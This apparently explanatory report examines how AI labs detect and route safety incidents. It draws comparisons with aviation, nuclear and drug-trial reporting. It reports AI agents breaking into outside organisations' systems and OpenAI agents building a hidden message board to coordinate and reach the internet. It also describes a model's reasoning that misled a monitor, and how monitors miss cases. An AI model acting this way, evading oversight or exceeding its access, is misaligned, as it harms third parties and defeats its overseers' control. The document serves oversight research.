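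A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. There had been a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into another organisation's systems in January, seven months earlier.

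The fourth incident was missed because its transcript never entered the review, so a better reviewer would not have helped. Anthropic says it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records itself, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure let the affected organisations start repairing the damage sooner. But 141,006 was the number of transcripts the search found, and a reader could easily mistake it for the total.

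The company then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

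This search provides much better evidence than the first because it covers over 3,000 times as many transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is a weaker test of its recall, since a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may do worse on other kinds of incidents. The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts without a model reading them, which is reasonable in a search for internet access but provides little evidence about harm done inside the company's own network.

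### A filter that kept no record

A lab can run later searches only if it has kept something to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that nearly made such searches impossible. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions.

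A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of what the classifiers would have flagged. As a result, no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer, and there was no list of flags to check later. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would still have received flags, and someone might have asked why the models were answering such requests.

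Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the human users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms, and 378 came from contractors hired to test the models with harmful requests. Staff read the other 62 in full, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations might have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

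The random sample of 30 is a sensible precaution, because a contractor hired to write harmful requests could have passed off a real one as part of the job. But the sample is small. If about 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, there would still have been roughly a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 30. The transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag are a larger source of uncertainty, since the reassuring result depends on its recall.

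Monitoring the number of flags could have exposed the fault much sooner. Sonnet 5's later check produced about 109 flags for each month of the gap. A working classifier might have produced more or fewer, but on a platform this busy, someone should have investigated a month with none. A lab can also send each filter a known harmful request every day and raise an alarm if no flag arrives, which would have caught this fault on the first day.

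Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar faults it does not know about. It also revised its February assessment of the risk from biological and chemical weapons from very low to low, because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms.

Keeping transcripts conflicts with the wishes of customers who want a company to store nothing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Its main reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, and it has caught several attacks on customers through compromised accounts by looking across requests. Keeping data for 30 days would also let Anthropic repeat a check after finding a faulty filter, but if the fault had lasted eleven months, most of the records from that period would already be deleted.

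### When a model's reasoning misleads its monitor

Even a monitor that reads the right transcript may misclassify it. In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of how its monitors would have handled the three incidents from July. One monitor combined the first stage of Anthropic's offline monitoring, which uses Opus 4.8, with the second-stage filter. Another, the auto-mode classifier in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, checks an agent's proposed actions before they run.

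| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Blocks 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Blocks 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flags the incident, thanks to the model's own remarks about the harm | Blocks 7% of actions |

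Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, although it was on the real internet and had plenty of evidence of that. The offline monitor read this reasoning and treated the model's actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

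Hiding the reasoning from every monitor could cause them to miss real incidents. The offline monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning, not because of the messages, tool calls or results. A lab could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and pass on anything that either version flags. This would double the number of monitor runs in the first stage and probably add false alarms, because a monitor that cannot see why a model is attacking something may flag a legitimate exercise.

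Anthropic's existing cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for attacks, would have blocked all three incidents. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, even when they scored only the model's actions. But the company does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations, because they flag so much legitimate work there. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, though it built those monitors after the incidents and with them in mind.

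People had reached a similar conclusion to the offline monitor. In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 believed the public software registry it was using was part of the simulation. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. It now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that allowed the model to continue. A human reviewer who received this transcript from the filter might therefore have dismissed it for the same reason the monitor did.

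An automated filter may work better when it reads less of the context. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool call's result without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been during the attack. The model could judge the evidence better when it had not first read or written an argument for ignoring it.

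### Reading random discards

The most direct way to estimate what a filter misses is to read a random sample of the cases it discarded. Reviewers don't need a theory of how the filter fails, and the method works well when the filter misses many serious cases. If 1% of the discarded cases are serious, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Randomly sampling the discarded runs works poorly when serious cases are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs a week, the strict threshold caught 6 of the 10 serious runs and left 4 among 99,894 discarded runs. A reviewer who read 300 of those at random would have about a 1.2% chance of finding any of the four. If she found none, she could say only that the share of serious runs was probably below 1%, which allows for up to about 1,000 misses. As a rule of thumb, if n random cases contain no serious one, the true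 share is probably below 3/n. To show that 100,000 discarded runs contain no more than 10 serious ones, she would need to read about 30,000 without finding a serious one, which would take the team in that example more than three and a half years.

Misses should be more common among discarded runs that scored just below the threshold, so reviewers can use their time better by reading more of those. But a monitor that relies on the model's own account of what it did may give a dangerous run a very low score, so the lab should also read a random sample of the lowest-scoring runs.

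### Planting known cases

A lab can create examples of rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with synthetic attacks, which GovAI describes as transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. The lab knows how many attacks it planted, so it can count how many the monitor flags.

To measure what its pipeline misses, a lab has to track planted attacks through every stage. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged attacks get through the later filters to a person. For example, a lab might plant 50 attacks, of which the first stage flags 45. If the second stage drops 15 of those and human reviewers escalate 27 of the remaining 30, the first stage has caught 90% of the attacks but the whole pipeline has caught only 54%. If the lab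 samples only a quarter of the relevant traffic, its chance of catching a real attack falls to about 14%.

GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the fraction of output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. A monitor that caught the January break-in seven months late would count as a success in a test of recall, but it would have been nearly useless to the victim.

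A lab learns little from planted cases unless they resemble real ones. An attack in which the model openly writes that it intends to cause harm is easy to flag. Before the summer of 2026, a lab might have planted hundreds of these without including a case in which the model insisted, sincerely or as an excuse, that nothing around it was real. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other companies can run it through their own monitors. It has a realism that synthetic attacks may lack, but it is only one case, and developers who train a monitor on it can no longer use it to test that monitor fairly.

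Human reviewers must also not know which cases are planted, or they may read those more carefully than usual. The lab can keep a hidden list of the planted cases and remove them after the reviewers have decided, before anyone shuts down a real system because of one. Planted cases take reading time away from real flags, so a team that reads 50 cases a week can handle perhaps two or three.

### Comparing two reviewers

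A lab can use real cases to estimate how many findings it misses by having two reviewers, human or automated, search the same material independently and then checking how much their results overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark some fish, release them and count how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that reviewer A finds 20 serious cases, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 cases are on both lists. B has found half of A's cases, which suggests that B finds about half of all serious cases. B's 15 would then be half of the total, so about 30 cases exist. The general formula is

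total ≈ (A's cases × B's cases) / cases in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different cases, which leaves about 5 of the estimated 30 that neither found. With such small numbers, the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36 through chance alone.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to find a case that A missed as one that A found. This assumption fails if some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose there are 40 serious cases, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds about 20 cases, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, about as many as the two found between them, so they seem to have missed almost nothing when they have missed about 16.

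The comparison cannot reveal a kind of case that neither reviewer can detect. Suppose the example of A and B had another 20 cases, all with reasoning that would mislead both reviewers. Their lists would not change and the formula would still give 30, but the true total would be 50, with 25 missed instead of 5.

OpenAI has published a comparison with this weakness. According to GovAI, the company reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. All the employees' cases are then on both lists, so the formula estimates a total equal to the number the monitor found, which leaves an estimate of zero misses. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

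When reviewers have very different blind spots, the formula overestimates the total instead. Anthropic's offline monitor and its auto-mode classifier would each have caught two of the three July incidents, but only the Opus 4.7 incident would have been caught by both. The formula therefore gives an estimate of four incidents, when the test included three. This error is less worrying for a lab, because two monitors that miss different cases catch more between them.

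Anthropic's checks could easily share blind spots, because Claude models did the judging in its internal monitoring, the contractor review and the search of 481 million transcripts, and similar arguments may mislead models with similar training. A related model can still be a useful reviewer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft Risk Report, and that the model's review criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. A criticism like this can be checked on its merits, but the same model's approval would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

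METR's investigation of the four incidents should bring in reviewers with different habits. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, which would take it into November if the work began when Anthropic announced it. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could let it draw its own sample, including from transcripts that Anthropic's searches passed over. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

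## How aviation, nuclear power and drug trials screen safety reports

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives outside reviewers access to one company's records for about eight weeks. In aviation, nuclear power and drug development, permanent staff have screened safety reports from many organisations for decades. Their experience shows how central screening works on a large scale, and what goes wrong when nobody acts on the warnings or when staff pass on too many.

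### Aviation: confidential reports and a few hundred alerts

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the other airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asked NASA to run one because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

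Anyone involved in flying can voluntarily send NASA a report. To encourage reports, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who broke a rule and reported it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no FAA violation on record for the previous five years.

Two analysts read each report sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days and decide how to process it, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they can alert an organisation with the power to fix it. They group reports of the same event and choose which ones need fuller analysis, sometimes phoning the reporter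 with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, add the analysed report to a public database and destroy the original.

NASA issues Alert Bulletins for time-critical information and For Your Information notices for less urgent hazards. It discusses some of these alerts in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. Any circumstance that might compromise safe flight can qualify for an alert, so screening depends more on the analysts' judgement than on a fixed threshold.

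NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed that year, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 a year. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023 and more than 8,150 by April 2026. That is a little over 300 a year, or about one for every 400 reports, though the ratio varies. The table takes its projection of the 2023 alerts from General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) and its monthly figures from two NASA newsletters, the anniversary issue and *New Year's Resolutions* (2026).

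| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 106,087 | About 243 | 437 |
| November 2025 | 8,843 | 29 | 305 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

NASA expects airlines' own reporting programmes to forward about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports, or 85%. A contractor processes the reports for about $3 million a year, or $24 each, which can pay for only a brief reading of most of them. Reports that do not lead to alerts still have uses. Researchers and the public have searched the database more than 420,000 times since 2006, and NASA credits the system with helping to shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

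NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and the recipients of its alerts do not have to reply. Between 1999 and 2006, annual response rates ranged from 24% to 36%, according to an old edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA could not tell them apart from those who ignored the alert. Alerts can lead to quick, practical fixes. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway's edge.

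The number of reports about a hazard does not show how often it occurs, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify the reports. When reports to a similar Air Charter Safety Foundation programme declined in 2025, the foundation could not tell whether flying had become safer or fewer employees were taking part.

### The collision over the Potomac

Many reports and measurements also failed to prevent the January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there between helicopters and aeroplanes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted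 in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers.

Safety filters that define incidents differently can give opposite impressions of the same airspace, which may help explain two conflicting findings about Washington. Investigators counted more than 15,200 separation incidents near Reagan National Airport since 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Yet a key FAA risk tool had found no near-collision in Washington's airspace among more than 800 incidents over three years, according to Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident*. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that the FAA still had no standard definition of a close-proximity event when the NTSB met. A manager who sees only the tool's output has no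 reason to ask for the investigators' count.

The board also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. These failures occurred inside the FAA and its air traffic organisation, so they do not show that ASRS screened badly. They support the case for an independent screener, since controllers who fear their managers can write to NASA instead. But even an independent screener depends on the recipient, in this case the FAA, to act on its findings.

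Outsiders could not easily make up for the FAA's inaction. FedScoop quotes the board's finding that limited access to and use of proximity data made it harder for industry and government bodies to identify the hazard. The FAA has been using AI to sort large volumes of pilot reports, but the board's chief data scientist, Loren Groff, said people still need to understand what the reports mean taken together.

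### Nuclear power: notices that demand an answer

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, is one of the American nuclear industry's two central screeners. It collects accounts of events from its members, picks those with lessons for other plants and circulates confidential reports on them. The more serious reports carry recommendations, and INPO's visiting teams check whether plants have followed them.

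The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also screens events, but with legal powers. By 2002, plants had to notify it of serious events within hours and send a written account within 60 days. If an event has lessons for other plants, the NRC can choose among several kinds of notice:

| Notice | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|
| Information notice | Consider whether the lesson applies, with no need to reply |
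| Generic letter | Usually reply in writing about what it has done or will do |
| Bulletin | Reply in writing about an urgent problem, often at short notice |
| Order | Carry out the NRC's instructions |

The NRC can demand more of recipients as the danger grows, whereas NASA can only label an alert urgent. The NRC also has inspectors permanently based at plants who can see whether anything has changed.

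These arrangements nearly failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, its operator found a pineapple-sized cavity in the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, probably for several years, and eaten through the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the core would probably have melted if the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed.

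Plant staff and NRC inspectors had both seen signs of the leak. By June 1999, staff were changing the filters on radiation monitors every two days instead of once a month, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They sent a yellowish-brown substance to a laboratory, but the company did not pursue the cause far enough. NRC inspectors knew about clogged air monitors and boric acid deposits on the lid. They did not know how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully describe them to colleagues, some of whom might have recognised the danger. Even with a full description, the NRC might not have acted. Its officials told GAO that it would have done so only if it had considered the signs significant.

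The NRC rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions, which also reduced the chance of discovery. It is sensible for a regulator to send inspectors where it expects the most trouble, but fewer inspections also produce less evidence that a good rating is wrong. A lab takes the same risk if it samples its best-behaved model least often.

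The industry already knew of the danger. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the lessons from Davis-Besse, reports two earlier cases of such corrosion, both in 1987. In 1988, the NRC sent a generic letter asking plants to have programmes for finding boric acid leaks. Working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) mention industry letters from 1993 and 1995 that used the 1988 letter as reassurance, arguing that its measures would let plants find leaks before a real problem arose. The notes also record a belief among NRC staff that dry boric acid was not corrosive.

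Notes from another meeting of the NRC task force list 70 event reports about boric acid leaks. According to the notes, 2.5 full-time posts had replaced an office that once had more than 80 staff to study operating experience. Plants had reported the leaks, but few people remained to analyze the reports together. These are working notes, not findings, but they are consistent with the task force's conclusion that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to adequately review and follow up relevant experience.

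An NRC bulletin with a deadline eventually led to the discovery of the cavity in FirstEnergy's reactor. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy replied with evidence that its reactor was safe and asked to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a compromise, and the plant shut down in mid-February. The inspection would probably have happened even later if FirstEnergy hadn't been required to reply. But its reply was wrong, so a screener that requires replies needs someone who can check them.

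The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Lessons Learned*. One was that the NRC check a sample of its past safety evaluations to see whether industry groups had taken the actions its conclusions relied on. A lab could do the same with a sample of findings that teams have marked as fixed. GAO was not reassured by the NRC's progress, because by 2004 the agency still had more than half of its planned actions left to carry out and had no adequate way to track whether its responses to incidents had solved the underlying problems. Reviews of earlier incidents had already identified poor communication, which later contributed to the incident at Davis-Besse.

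### Drug trials: asking for fewer reports

The doctors who run a drug trial at each site, called investigators, report serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, to the trial's sponsor. The sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for the trial, decides which events require an expedited report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the other investigators. These reports are due within 7 to 15 days. Many trial patients are already very ill, so serious events are common even when the drug is harmless. An investigator who reads that a patient at another hospital has had a heart attack usually cannot tell whether her own patients are in danger.

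In September 2010, the FDA published a rule to reduce the number of such reports. It took effect in March 2011, and the FDA gave sponsors until September of that year to comply fully. Slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that works on trial methods, list the elimination of uninformative individual reports among its aims (CTTI (2021) describes this as a higher threshold for sponsors). A sponsor should not send an expedited report of a single event if there is little reason to believe that the drug caused it. The rule recognises several kinds of evidence:

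| Evidence that the drug may be the cause | Example |
|---|---|
| One case of an uncommon event that is strongly associated with drugs | Severe liver injury |
| One or more cases of an event that is rare in the patients being studied | A torn tendon |
| A higher rate of the event in the treated group than in a comparison group | Heart attacks in elderly patients |

The last kind requires aggregate analysis, in which the sponsor compares rates between the trial's groups instead of judging patients one by one. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 500 elderly people and a placebo to another 500, and 20 people on the drug and 10 on the placebo have heart attacks. No doctor could tell which of the 20 heart attacks the drug had caused. But if the drug had no effect, at least 20 of the 30 heart attacks would occur in the drug group only about 5% of the time. An investigator learns more from one report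 of this comparison than from 30 separate reports.

Such comparisons are awkward because doctors and sponsors usually do not know which patients received the drug, and learning this could bias the trial. The FDA issued final guidance on the rule in December 2012 and a new draft for sponsors in 2021. Under the draft, a sponsor can either have a separate team regularly compare the treated and untreated patients, or predict how often an event should occur in the whole trial and look at the two groups separately only if the rate is well above the prediction.

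The rule did not quickly stop uninformative reports. Most sponsors had not changed their approach by December 2011, according to a survey that month. The FDA later audited expedited reports to its cancer drug office, and only 14% were informative, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. In the article, FDA official Jonathan Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. He and his colleagues published their conclusion in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues, 2016).

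The audit covered cancer drugs, and cancer patients have many serious events because of their disease, so the share may be higher in other fields. The share could also have been even lower before the rule, so 14% alone is not enough to tell whether the rule helped. But it does show that a filter can still be far from its target several years after a clear criterion is published.

Some errors occur before the sponsor screens a report. Byatt, Mileham and colleagues point out in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that investigators often classify events as serious when they are not, or wrongly attribute them to the drug. Sponsors have little reason to correct these mistakes, because regulators and patients may blame them for withholding a report that later proves important, while sending a useless one mainly wastes other people's time. In a paper covered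 by RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*, FDA authors asked sponsors to find and fix the causes of over-reporting. In a response to that paper, the cancer specialist Apostolia Tsimberidou asked the FDA to work with industry and investigators on standard electronic forms.

The FDA also planned to receive the reports digitally, which would help it detect real signals and identify uninformative reports. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* describes this plan and a call for consistent thresholds when judging causes. Better software would make the FDA's own reading easier but would help investigators less, since they would still have to read whatever sponsors send.

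### What a central screener saves and what it risks

The three fields divide the work in different ways:

| | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power (NRC and INPO) | Drug trials (2010 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Volunteers, mainly aviation staff | Plant operators | Investigators, to the sponsor |
| Who screens | NASA's analysts | The regulator and an industry body | The sponsor |
| Criterion | Expert judgement of a hazard | Significance for other plants | Evidence that the drug caused a serious, unexpected event |
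| What goes out | Two grades of alert, plus a database | Graded notices | Expedited reports |
| Duty of recipients | None | From none to a written reply or compliance | Review the report and protect patients |
| Main failure here | Few recorded responses | Warnings that plants and the NRC did not follow up | Too many uninformative reports |

A central screener saves the most time when many people would otherwise read the same reports. Suppose a sponsor sends 100 reports to 200 investigators, and each reading takes $50 of a doctor's time, for a total of $1 million. If one screener first reads all 100 for $5,000 and forwards only the 14 informative ones, the investigators' readings cost $140,000, which brings the total to $145,000. In the rule p × B > c, c is the cost of one reading multiplied by the number of readers, so a report should meet a much higher threshold to go to everybody than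 to go to a single analyst.

A central screener's mistakes also affect everybody. If it drops one of the 14 informative reports, all 200 investigators miss it. Suppose instead 20 plants receive a puzzling warning, and each has a 10% chance of recognising what it means. If they judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will recognise it, which is better than a central expert with a 70% chance. In practice their judgements would overlap, because they share training and assumptions. For example, the belief that dry boric acid was harmless could have misled many of them at once.

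A searchable database gives some of the benefit of having many readers without sending every report to all of them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has one, but its analysts choose which reports to analyse fully and include, and they destroy the originals. NASA keeps only a broad category for the reports left out, so it could not search them again for a new kind of hazard the way Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. Destroying the originals protects the people who file reports, and NASA would receive far fewer reports without their trust.

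Nobody has tested these designs against each other, and the fields differ too much for their accident rates to show which is best. The cases suggest that a screener's authority should depend on where reports tend to get stuck. NASA's analysts seem to have had more trouble getting answers than finding hazards. At Davis-Besse, the NRC already had the authority to demand an answer, but its inspectors did not recognise what rust and boric acid on the reactor lid could mean. More authority would not have helped them without that knowledge.

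### Which parts would work at an AI lab

A reactor stays in service for decades, so a 1988 letter was still relevant to Davis-Besse in 2002. An AI lab may replace a model within months, so a warning about one version can be out of date before a central team finishes analysing it. Warnings about training environments, test software and monitors stay relevant longer because labs reuse these systems across models. For example, a warning that one model writes notes to a reviewer may soon be obsolete, but a warning that tasks mentioning a reviewer can teach a model to write for one could be useful to every team that designs tasks.

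Five working days is fast enough for a report of a badly painted runway marking, but too slow for an agent that is attacking a company's servers. A central unit would therefore suit lessons that other teams or labs can apply later, while on-call responders handle live alerts. Such lessons can be useful. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But unlike the other airline, which knew before the TWA crash that its crew had nearly hit the mountain, Anthropic had not noticed its incidents in April, so a clearing house could not have warned anyone about them.

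Labs have fewer serious incidents to compare than aviation or medicine, but they can often repeat an experiment in ways that a doctor cannot. Suppose an update raises the rate of a dangerous action from 1 in 10,000 runs to 3 in 10,000. If a lab ran each version 100,000 times, it would expect about 10 dangerous actions from the old version and 30 from the new one. If the versions were equally dangerous, the new one would account for at least 30 of the 40 by chance in only about one in 900 such comparisons. The lab would still need tests that resembled real use and a monitor that recognised the dangerous action.

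Labs could use the FDA's criteria as a model for these judgements. A lab could list events that are alarming enough to pass on after a single case, such as a model disabling its own monitor. It could pass on an odd behaviour after a few cases if older models never showed it. For common faults, such as ignoring a minor instruction, it could compare rates rather than send every instance to every team, which would repeat the sponsors' mistake.

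Of these screeners, the sponsor is also the most like a lab's own safety staff, since both work for an organisation that wants its product to reach the market. Yet sponsors report too much, while a launch team has an incentive to report too little. This is probably because the FDA requires reports and can punish sponsors that don't submit them, whereas many internal findings at a lab have no outside recipient. A legal duty to report could correct the launch team's bias, but it could also overwhelm the recipients unless the law defined what was worth reporting.

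An outside screener would have less reason to favour a launch but would need to understand the evidence. The NRC's inspectors worked at the plant and still missed the meaning of the deposits, so an evaluator inside a lab would need training on known failures and specialists to call when something looked odd. ASRS's confidentiality would be hard to copy. A pilot is one of many thousands, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Companies could more easily share warnings confidentially with each other, as at INPO, but the public could not check what they did with them.

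The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. To match INPO, the Forum would also need to visit its members and check whether they had acted on the warnings they received.

Public bodies have begun to collect reports too. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Both kinds of report are compulsory and limited to serious cases, so they resemble the nuclear industry's event reports more than ASRS. A model's stray notes to a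 reviewer would probably fall well below either threshold, so any warning a lab gave others about them would be voluntary.

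## Getting a finding to the team that can act on it

Central screeners decide which reports deserve attention, but someone still has to get each report to a person who can act on it. In May and June 2026, OpenAI staff twice noticed AI agents passing messages to one another through a channel the company had not given them. In July, agents that had built a similar channel broke into Hugging Face. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response had not known about the messages.

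### Why a true finding can stop

A finding has an owner if one named person has to decide what to do about it. Unusual problems in systems that several teams share often have no owner. For example, the staff who train a lab's models and the staff who test them may use the same software repository, which an infrastructure team maintains and a security team protects. If an agent does something strange there, each team can reasonably assume that another team is responsible or that somebody has already reported it.

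Labs also sort findings into categories, and new behaviour may fit none of them. OpenAI acknowledged after the July incident that what agents do does not always match the usual safety or security categories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. Such posts may involve no stolen data or harmed customers, so a lab that looks for those signs could fail to assign the case to any team.

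Laws can have the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale.

One remedy is to accept reports that fit no category. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway. Contractors, however, should first tell their own employer if their concern is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI employees. The employer will then inform OpenAI "as appropriate", but it may have nobody who understands how models behave.

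A finding may also reach someone who doesn't know enough to see why it matters. Nuclear inspectors, for example, saw boric acid on a reactor lid and did not know how serious it could be. This is especially likely with on-call staff, who work in shifts and may see an alert without its history. Some people who would understand a finding may not have permission to read it.

Losses compound across handovers, as they do across the stages of a filter. A finding that passes through five people, each with a 90% chance of sending it on correctly, has a 59% chance of arriving.

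### What OpenAI staff saw before the break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many tasks, it gave the agents no internet access or way to communicate. But the agents could reach an internal software repository, and they found they could leave notes in it. In an early note, one agent asked whether any others had a file it was missing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the notes grew into a message board where agents also shared ways to reach the internet.

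The table lists the findings in order, from the first observation to the day OpenAI understood what had happened. It is based on that summary and the longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who saw what | What they concluded | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | Before it reached the leaders of the July response |
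| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | Before it reached the same leaders |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the repository | They could fix the weaknesses they had found and rebuild | The fix went ahead, but the leaders did not know about the board |
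| 17 July | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had suffered an attack | OpenAI's own data might be at risk | OpenAI asked about its data as a customer and did not yet suspect its agents |
| 19–20 July | Responders followed up a new alert and compared evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack | It reached the people who could stop the evaluation |

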